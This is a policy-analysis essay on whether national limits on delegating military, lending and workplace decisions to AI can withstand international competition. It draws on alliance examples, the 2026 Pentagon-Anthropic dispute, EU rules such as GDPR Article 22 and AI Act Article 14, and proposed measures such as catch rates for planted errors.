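West Germany expanded codetermination while American and other allied troops helped defend it against the Soviet Union. Sweden stayed out of NATO until 2024, but it built its own fighter aircraft and kept a large conscript army while most of its workers belonged to unions. Labor institutions therefore survived both in a country with formal allies and in one without them, probably because they did little to weaken either country's defenses.

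A restraint on AI could weaken a country far more, and a small country might need an ally to make up the difference. If the ally's forces deter any attack, the small country can accept a weaker army as well as a lower income. But the ally could insist in return that both armies use the same automated command system, or that the small country spend more on defense.

The ally may also control the AI itself. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares AI to combat aircraft. A country that buys foreign aircraft depends on the seller for parts, and one that uses another country's airfield can lose access to it. The paper's model of competition over AI is qualitative, so it identifies this danger but doesn't estimate how likely it is. A small country that kept people trained to make decisions would lose less if its ally cut off access to the AI.

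A small state protected by allies can keep restricting AI delegation when other states don't, for as long as the alliance lasts. Such protection does little for a great power, which has no stronger ally to rely on. The small state's freedom to restrict delegation may even depend on the great power not doing so, because someone in the alliance has to match the rival.

Most countries do not build the most advanced AI models, so their civilian rules have little effect on the global balance of power. If Denmark required people rather than AI to decide every loan application, neither the United States nor China would become noticeably stronger or weaker. Small allied states therefore have more freedom to restrict delegation than the two countries that lead in AI.

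It also does not help a small state with a hostile neighbor and no reliable ally. Milner and Solstad note that states rely overwhelmingly on technology invented abroad, and that much of the difference in their economic development comes from how intensively they use it. Even if two rivals both import their AI, their rules on its use can still change their relative strength.

### When delegation loses wars

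Faster decisions are an advantage only if they are good enough. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The largely automated system had classified both aircraft as missiles, and its crews had little time to question it. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm.

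Hendrycks and his coauthors warn of a "flash war", in which a small AI error sets off retaliation before anyone can stop it. They compare this to the flash crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. They also expect that officers who must approve every action will just click "accept, accept, accept", so they suggest that human approval may matter more for severe or escalatory attacks than for every small engagement.

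This distinction fits the example of the base. The defenders have no time to approve each shot at the 200 drones, and a mistaken shot may destroy one friendly aircraft. A strike on another country's capital can usually wait ten minutes for approval, and a mistaken strike could start a war.

Automated forces also depend on equipment that an enemy can attack. Clancy and Naugle cite Iran's use of drones to target data centers. An army whose officers can still command without AI would keep fighting after losing a data center, although some AI systems can run on the weapons themselves.

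Unreliable AI gives even great powers a military reason to keep people in charge of some decisions. Because this reason applies to every army, it leads countries toward the same rule. In November 2024, for example, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The danger of error can therefore preserve restraint on delegation without preserving differences between countries' rules, and this protection weakens as AI becomes more reliable.

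### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A 2026 dispute showed how quickly a government can turn against limits on military AI. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the court's opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". On February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term.

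Anthropic refused on February 26, and its chief executive explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). Amodei wrote that using AI to defend democracies was of existential importance, and that the department already used Claude widely, for example in intelligence analysis. But he considered some uses a threat to democratic values, and others beyond what current technology could do safely and reliably. In a later statement, Anthropic said that operational decisions belonged to the military and that its exceptions concerned only broad areas of use.

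The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal. According to the German broadcaster DW, he also said it did not want autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement. The two sides therefore disagreed more about who should set the limits than about what the military should do.

In March, Hegseth declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a "significant supply chain risk", and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic went to court, and in April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the decision while it considered the case. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the court weighed financial harm to one company against judges managing how the department "secures vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

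In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, reached a different conclusion, ruling that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She pointed out that the department had kept seeking a contract with Anthropic, which made little sense if it feared sabotage. Her ruling still let the Pentagon stop buying Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

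In September, the appeals court voted two to one to uphold the department's exclusion of Claude under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

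The dispute is good evidence that a company's contract terms only weakly restrain a government that can buy elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about national laws, because Congress could impose the same limits on every supplier, and a contract that allows "any lawful use" still forbids unlawful ones. The department also did not argue that a rival's autonomous weapons forced it to build its own. But the April order suggests that judges will give weight to claims of military need even in the country with the world's most powerful armed forces.

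### Whether a leading country could reassure its rivals

Countries would have less reason to delegate out of fear if they believed that the leader in AI would not threaten their survival. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could credibly promise this. They use "restraint" to mean not using powerful AI to destroy or subjugate other states, which is different from limiting delegation. The two are connected because, they warn, frightened governments might develop and use AI more recklessly to keep up.

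The main concern is that a rival might attack before the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. Spending money to show good intentions would not help much. An aggressive government that could gain $10 trillion by dominating its rivals would gladly spend $1 trillion on reassurance first, so the spending would not distinguish it from a peaceful one.

A deposit works better in principle. If the United States placed $12 trillion in assets with a third party and would forfeit them by attacking, an attack would cost it more than it gained. Patell and Guest suggest keeping American AI chips in another country, where the United States could use them remotely but the host could seize or destroy them after an attack. However, AI could make the possible gains so large that no affordable deposit would match them, and a sufficiently powerful country might take its chips back by force. The country's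 leaders and their aims could also change after they made the promise.

The United States could instead make an attack technically impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with one. Rivals would have to verify that the known systems would always refuse and that no secret systems existed. A limit on military delegation would be similarly hard to verify. Inspectors can count drones, but a software update can remove the requirement that an officer approve before a drone fires.

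Partial reassurance may be enough, because a rival is unlikely to be certain that it faces a mortal threat. Suppose it sees a 20% chance that AI can give one country overwhelming power, a 50% chance that the United States would be that country, and a 20% chance that the United States would then destroy its rivals. The rival's overall estimate of being destroyed this way is 2%. Measures that halved the third probability would cut that to 1%, which might make waiting look safer than attacking.

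Patell and Guest recommend combining several modest measures, such as regular diplomacy, stronger congressional control over the use of force, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI systems should behave. These measures could calm a rival that was worried only about its survival. They would do less to calm one that also wanted influence abroad, because a country that restrained delegation could lose that influence even if no one threatened to attack it.

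## What national differences show so far, and what evidence would settle the question

Countries at similar levels of wealth already differ in how much they use AI and in what their laws let it decide. Researchers have measured AI use fairly well, but hardly anyone has measured delegation, so the available figures are only indirect evidence on the question.

### How much people use AI at work

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed about 21,000 workers in January and February 2026. They found that 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% in six European countries. The European shares ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in Britain. American workers spent 5.2% of all working hours using AI, about twice the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than three times the share in Germany, France and Italy.

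The gap exists partly because Americans more often work in the kinds of jobs and firms where people use AI. The researchers calculated that American use would be 6.1 percentage points lower if the United States had a European mix of occupations, industries, firm sizes and workers. That is about 55% of the average gap of 10.9 points, and the same adjustment eliminates the gap with Sweden. Price does not explain the gap, since a subscription costs about the same everywhere before tax.

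The calculation accounts for nearly all of the gap when it also includes whether employers encourage their staff to use AI. Encouragement may partly result from use, because a firm whose employees already like AI has more reason to support it.

Workers also answered three questions about their managers: whether pay and bonuses reward performance, whether promotion depends more on performance than on length of service, and whether anyone acts when an employee keeps performing badly. Where the combined score was one standard deviation higher, the share of workers using AI was 9.6 percentage points higher. Seniority rules and job protection make some of these practices harder, so labor institutions may slow the spread of AI by limiting how firms manage people.

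Sweden shows that broad collective bargaining need not prevent firms from adopting AI. Collective agreements cover about nine in ten Swedish employees, yet in early 2025, 9% of Swedish firms used AI to produce goods or services, compared with 7% in the United States and 4% in the EU. The European survey excludes firms with fewer than ten employees, which probably makes Sweden's figure slightly too high.

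So far the differences in AI use between countries are worth little money. By workers' own estimates, AI saved an average of 2.3% of their time in the past week in the United States and 1.0–1.8% in the European countries. These averages include people who do not use AI. If people turned all of that time into output, AI has raised American productivity by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points relative to those countries. That is a difference in the level of productivity, not its annual growth, and it is at most about a quarter of the cost of a 5% labor rule.

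Productivity statistics support the same conclusion. Across 29 European countries, cumulative productivity growth up to 2024 was 2 to 5 points higher in industries where 10 percentage points more firms used AI. The same industries had shown no such advantage in 2015–2019, before AI use rose sharply. Bick and colleagues stress that none of these estimates is causal. Industries that were improving for other reasons may have adopted AI sooner.

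Europe also fell behind in an earlier wave of technology. Between 1995 and 2025, output per hour rose 85% in the United States but only 29% in the euro area, so the euro area's level fell by about 30% relative to the American one. Earlier research links the divergence to computers and communications. Germany kept its works councils throughout, though its collective bargaining weakened. Because the gap was large, this is useful evidence on whether a country that falls behind gives up its labor rules. But Germans never faced a clear choice between those rules and American growth, since nobody had shown that the rules caused the gap.

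### Job protection and the spread of AI

Cette and colleagues studied labor rules directly, using a survey of firms in 15 EU countries and 24 industries from 2021 to 2025. Strict rules on hiring and firing should matter most in industries with high worker turnover, so the researchers checked whether those industries lagged further behind low-turnover ones in countries with strict rules.

In high-turnover industries, strict job protection rules were associated with lower AI use, and in particular with fewer firms using three or more AI technologies. The rules had no clear link with the share of firms that used no AI, so they seem to limit how much AI firms use more than whether they start using it. Cette and colleagues suggest that a firm has to reorganize its staff to profit from AI, and that job protection makes this expensive.

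Labor rules could also speed up AI adoption by making people more expensive than machines, as Kulveit and colleagues argue. In these data, the slowing effect is stronger. But the method compares industries within each country, so it cannot show whether countries with strict rules use less AI overall.

Job protection and union strength may also affect AI adoption differently. The countries where more than 20% of firms used at least three AI technologies in 2025 were Sweden, Belgium, Denmark and Finland. All four have powerful unions, but Danish employers can dismiss workers fairly easily.

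Firms' reasons for avoiding AI have changed too. On average over 2021–2024, industries in which more firms worried about privacy, ethics and unclear law used less AI. By 2025 that link had disappeared, and AI use was instead lower in industries where more firms lacked expertise, data or suitable equipment. Firms may have learned what the law allowed, or they may have stopped letting it hold them back, but the survey cannot show which.

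### Why use does not measure delegation

Bick and colleagues asked workers, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The European survey asks firms which AI technologies they use, and one item on its list covers both automating workflows and assisting decisions. A bank whose officers read AI summaries can therefore give the same answers as one whose AI approves loans on its own.

Surveys of workers can show AI use falling while delegation to AI rises. Suppose a bank has 100 loan officers who all use AI but make every decision themselves. The bank then lets the AI decide alone and keeps only ten officers to handle complaints. The number of employees using AI falls from 100 to 10, although the bank now delegates nearly all of its loan decisions.

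Differences between European countries in firms' AI use are also hard to interpret, because they have grown in absolute terms but shrunk slightly relative to average use. The standard deviation across countries rose from 4.9 percentage points in 2021 to 10.0 in 2025, while average use in the EU rose from 8% to 20%.

Temporary gaps are normal while a technology spreads. Suppose use in every country rises from 3% to 10%, 30%, 60%, 85% and 95% at two-year intervals, but one country runs two years late. It trails the others by 7 points at first, then 20, 30, 25 and finally 10. Anyone who measured use only while the gap was widening would see the countries growing apart, although all of them will reach the same level.

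### Rules for developers and rules for decisions

Comparisons of national AI laws often mix rules about building AI with rules about who makes decisions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027. Neither law reserves any decision for a person, so a bank could let a model make all its lending decisions even if the model's developer complied fully with both.

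Rules for developers should also be easier to keep than limits on delegation. A developer writes one safety framework for a model that may make a billion decisions, so the compliance cost per decision is tiny. Even if SB 53 survives for thirty years, that would be weak evidence that limits on delegation can last.

Politicians can support safety rules for AI developers and reject limits on how employers use AI. In the fall of 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, which requires large developers of frontier AI models to publish their safety frameworks. Two weeks later he vetoed SB 7, which would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers.

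### Europe's ban on purely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the broadest restraint on delegation now in force and has applied across the EU since 2018. It covers decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as refusing a loan. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban on fully automated decisions, with exceptions such as when a contract requires the decision or the person explicitly consents.

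Laws restricting automated decisions are much older than modern AI. A 1978 French law barred courts from basing judgments about a person's behavior on an automated profile. For most of the time since, countries gave up little by keeping such rules, because computers could not make most of these decisions well. Their long survival is therefore weak evidence that they will last now that computers can make these decisions well.

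A firm can try to escape Article 22 by having a person sign off on automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. The court was in effect asking who had really made the decision, and the same distinction between form and substance matters for labor institutions.

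In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the article in a package of changes to digital law. EDRi (2026), an association of European digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would end the general ban on automated decisions, which allows only limited exceptions. A firm could justify an automated decision as necessary for a contract, such as a bank loan, even if a person could have made the decision.

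National governments resisted the changes to Article 22, at least at first. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise among them appeared to drop those changes. The governments settled their joint position on the package on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the European Parliament should settle its own position in February, after which the two will negotiate. Article 22 therefore remained unchanged in December 2026.

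The negotiations over the EU's Digital Omnibus offer support to both sides of the argument about competition. The Irish minister who spoke for the governments said the package would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation" (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). But unions and consumer groups fought the Commission's plans, and the governments' early draft suggests that their opposition had some success.

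Britain has already gone further. Its Data (Use and Access) Act of 2025 replaced the ban in Article 22, which Britain had inherited from the EU, with a general permission for most automated decisions. Firms must tell people about such decisions and let them contest them or ask for a person to step in. China, one of the two leading AI powers, has a rule that is closer on paper to the EU's than Britain's is. Since 2021, its Personal Information Protection Law has given people the right to refuse decisions made solely by machine that have a major effect on them.

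### The AI Act's postponed duties

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the temptation to trust it too much, disregard its output and stop it. The article does not require a person to decide each case, except in certain uses of facial recognition and similar technology, where two people must confirm a match.

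These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. According to the National Law Review, the first group includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 14 will therefore not apply to the loan officer's software for another year.

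The official reasons for the delay are administrative, and the regulation does not mention foreign rivals. The technical standards that developers need in order to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would check compliance. The regulation describes the resulting burden as "heavier than expected" and states that the delay does not lower the level of protection.

The 16-month delay could simply allow time to finish the standards, since enforcing a rule that nobody yet knows how to follow would make little sense. It could also be the first of several delays. One postponement is poor evidence for either reading, but a second, after the standards are ready, would be hard to explain without pressure from industry or fear of falling behind.

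Two details matter more than the dates. A developer that lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling that model afterward without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change. A bank could therefore keep buying an old system for years, though few AI products stay unchanged for long. The regulation also softened firms' duty to train staff, from ensuring that employees understand the AI they use to taking measures to support their learning. Article 14 relies on people who understand the system, so this change could weaken it in practice.

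The regulation loosened some rules, but it also added a ban on AI systems meant to make realistic sexual images of people without their consent.

### Works councils, union contracts and dismissals

German works councils have had a say since 1972 in the use of technology that can monitor employees, and since 2021 they have had a right to outside expert advice when an employer introduces AI. These rights are limited. In 2024 a labor court in Hamburg refused to let a works council stop employees from using ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer could not see what they did. If a bank let AI make loan decisions on its own, the council could negotiate compensation for the officers who lost their jobs, but it could not require the bank to keep officers making the decisions.

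The United States, the standard example of a liberal market economy, has a clearer restraint. The contract for dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, which runs until 2030, bars port equipment that works without any human involvement. The dockworkers could win this ban, as few other workers could, because a strike closes the ports and the ports cannot move abroad.

Chinese arbitrators and courts have limited what employers may do after delegating work to AI. In a case that Beijing's labor authorities published in December 2025, a firm had dismissed a map data collector because it was switching to AI. The arbitrators ruled that the switch was the firm's own business choice, not an unforeseeable change that would justify ending his contract. A court in Hangzhou later ruled against another firm on similar grounds. These rulings protect workers' jobs but don't stop firms from delegating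 decisions to AI. They could still slow delegation by reducing what employers save, much as job protection does in Europe.

| Rule | Can a bank let AI alone decide loans? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Applies from January 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only under an exception | In force, amendment under discussion |
| Britain's 2025 data act | Usually, but customers can ask for a person | In force |
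| China's 2021 data law | Yes, unless the customer refuses | In force |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, if people can oversee the system | Postponed to December 2027 |
| German works council rights | Yes | In force |
| Chinese dismissal rulings | Yes, but it may have to keep the officers | Decided case by case |

Most of these rules would let the bank delegate. Countries differ more in how they regulate AI than in how firmly they reserve decisions for people, so there are still few national limits on delegation whose survival anyone could test.

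### What to measure

The basic measure is the share of decisions that AI makes without a person's involvement. A regulator could count a loan decision as delegated if it took effect before anyone had opened the file. Banks' software usually records this, so the count would not depend on what employees remember or admit.

The count misses the officer who signs whatever the AI recommends, so a regulator also needs to know how well people check. Planted errors of constant difficulty can help measure this. An officer could also write down her decision before seeing the AI's in a random 2% of real applications. Suppose she disagrees with the AI in 12% of these cases but overrules it in only 1% of ordinary ones. This would suggest that she defers to the AI in about eleven of every twelve cases where she would have decided differently on her own. She may be right to defer if the AI is better, but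 she is no longer making the decision in any useful sense.

Both figures are necessary because either can mislead on its own. If every application contains the same small risk of an AI error, the share of errors that people stop is

share of cases a person reviews × share of errors the reviewer catches.

Suppose one country requires banks to have a person review every application, but the reviewers are rushed and catch only 10% of errors. Another country has no such law, but its banks choose to review 30% of applications and catch 60% of the errors in them. Reviewers then catch 18% of all errors in the second country and 10% in the first, although comparing only the laws would suggest that human review is more effective in the first.

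### Traded and sheltered industries

If foreign competition weakens restraints, it should weaken them first in industries that compete abroad, such as insurance for large companies or telephone customer support, and less in family courts, schools and lending to local shops. Comparing the two groups directly would exaggerate the effect if AI is better at the work that countries trade. Making the same comparison in a country without the restraint can correct for this, as in these invented figures.

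| Decisions made without a person | At the start | Five years later | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraining country, traded industries | 10% | 40% | +30 |
| Restraining country, sheltered industries | 10% | 20% | +10 |
| Other country, traded industries | 30% | 75% | +45 |
| Other country, sheltered industries | 30% | 60% | +30 |

In the country that restrains AI delegation by law, delegation grew by 20 points more in traded industries than in sheltered ones. In the country without such a law, the difference was 15 points. Only the remaining 5 points suggest that foreign competition weakened the restraint. This is a cautious estimate, because competition also pushes firms in the second country to delegate.

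Industries sheltered from trade can still pick up habits from traded industries through the software they buy. A family court faces no foreign rival, but its software may come from a company that designs for the world market. If that software makes human approval optional, the court may come to treat it as optional too.

### Laws that begin or change on a known date

Article 14 will begin to apply to lending software in December 2027. Because the date is known in advance, researchers have a good opportunity to compare how often loan officers overrule the AI before and after it. Systems that are exempt because they are older models could serve as a comparison group. But researchers will need figures from before the deadline, and regulators have about a year left to start collecting them.

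Developers' releases before the deadline will also help show how much the duties cost. One early sale exempts later copies of the same model, so a developer that expects the duties to be expensive has a reason to release products in the fall of 2027. A rush of releases would suggest a high cost. If there is no rush, the duties may cost little. Similarly, Finnish firms did not cluster just below 150 employees, which suggested that worker representation cost them little. The lack of a rush would be weaker evidence than the Finnish result, though, because developers who redesign their products every few months would gain little from the exemption.

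Britain's change to Article 22 may be an even better test, since British and Irish banks used to work under the same rule. Some banks lend to similar customers on both sides of the Irish border. If their branches in Northern Ireland automate more decisions than those in the Republic, the EU's ban has an effect. If there is no difference, the ban may have no effect, or the banks may prefer to use one system that satisfies the stricter law. We could probably find out which by interviewing the banks.

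### Temporary bans

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy until April 28. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. The Italians' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. Meanwhile, more Italians used tools that get around internet blocks.

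The quick recovery could mean that people did not need ChatGPT much and lost little from the ban. It could equally mean that they had found a way to keep using it and the ban did little to stop them. The ban also covered only one product, at a time when people used AI far more for advice than for decisions.

Researchers would learn more from a similar ban today, but a government is unlikely to impose one for research. Failures and suspensions of AI services are a reasonable substitute. When a bank loses its AI for a week, researchers can see how many loans its officers still decide, how good those decisions are and how much business moves to rivals. If each interruption does more damage than the last, the gains from delegation are growing, and people may be losing the ability to manage without AI. But researchers who judge by short interruptions will overestimate the harm of a lasting restriction,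 because a bank that knew it had to rely on people would hire and train more of them.

### How long to wait

Effects on national income take the longest to detect. Suppose growth in two similar countries differs by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points a year, and each year's difference is independent of the last. After *n* years, the standard error of the average difference is 1.5 / √*n*. By the usual rule of two standard errors, detecting a true difference of *d* points takes

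*n* = (3 / *d*)² years.

A restraint on delegation that slowed national growth by 3 percentage points a year would show up in growth figures after one year. The effect would take nine years to show up if the restraint slowed growth by 1 point, 36 years at half a point, and 225 years at 0.2 points. National figures will therefore settle the question soon if the gains from delegation are as large as the boldest forecasts suggest. If the gains are modest, those figures will take too long to settle it, and researchers will have to rely on comparisons between firms and industries.

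The human side is quicker to measure, because a large bank could plant thousands of errors a year and detect a fall in the share caught within two or three years. But a few years without a clear decline would be weak evidence that the rate will hold. In German manufacturing, for example, the coverage of industry-wide agreements fell by about 1.7 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2013. After three years, an observer would have seen a drop of only about 5 points and might well have called the system stable.

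The number of years a law limiting AI delegation survives also matters less than how much it costs the country in that time. If AI is barely better than people, the law could last a decade without showing that it can withstand competition. Its survival starts to be evidence of that once the law costs about 5% of income, as much as a heavy labor rule. Depending on whose forecast is right, a country might reach that point in three years or in thirty.

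### What each view predicts

Hall and Soskice, Streeck, and Freeman give reasons to expect institutions to persist. Baccaro and Howell expect them to remain formally in place but lose their effect. None of them was writing about AI, so the first two columns of predictions extend their arguments to it. The third column follows Kulveit and colleagues.

| Test | Restraints persist | Form survives, substance goes | Competition defeats restraints |
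|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions made without a person | Stay rarer where the law restrains them | Stay rarer on paper | Become common everywhere |
| Planted errors that reviewers catch | Steady | Fall in most workplaces | Fall fastest where foreign rivals delegate |
| Traded and sheltered industries | Restraints hold in both | Restraints weaken in both | Restraints weaken first in traded ones |
| After Article 14 applies | Officers overrule AI more often and continue to | More paperwork, little lasting change | Further delays and wider exemptions |
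| Interruptions of AI services | Losses stay manageable | Officers turn out to be out of practice | Losses grow and customers leave for good |
| Restraint costs about 5% of income | Voters and some employers defend it | The law stays and exceptions multiply | Parliament repeals it |

Several likely results would fit more than one column. If catch rates fall equally in traded and sheltered industries, the law has lost substance, but the cause could be domestic cost-cutting, boredom or software designed abroad. Slow growth in a country with a restraint could come from poor management, which already seems to explain much of Europe's lag in AI use. A restraint could also survive because other countries adopted the same one, in which case its survival would not show that national differences can last.

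Repeal is also ambiguous evidence, because citizens may come to trust AI more than officials, as Davidson thinks they perhaps should. Opinion polls can help identify the cause. If support for human decisions collapses before parliament acts, competition may have had little to do with the repeal. If most voters still want the law and say they would accept its cost, but parliament repeals it citing foreign rivals, that would strongly support the third view. Even then, it would matter whether the rivals were really pulling ahead.

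The hardest result to explain away would be a catch rate that stayed steady for ten years in an industry with strong foreign rivals, under a law that costs the country several percent of its income. Neither of the other two views predicts that. No country has yet passed a broad law of this kind, and in most countries nobody records the catch rate.
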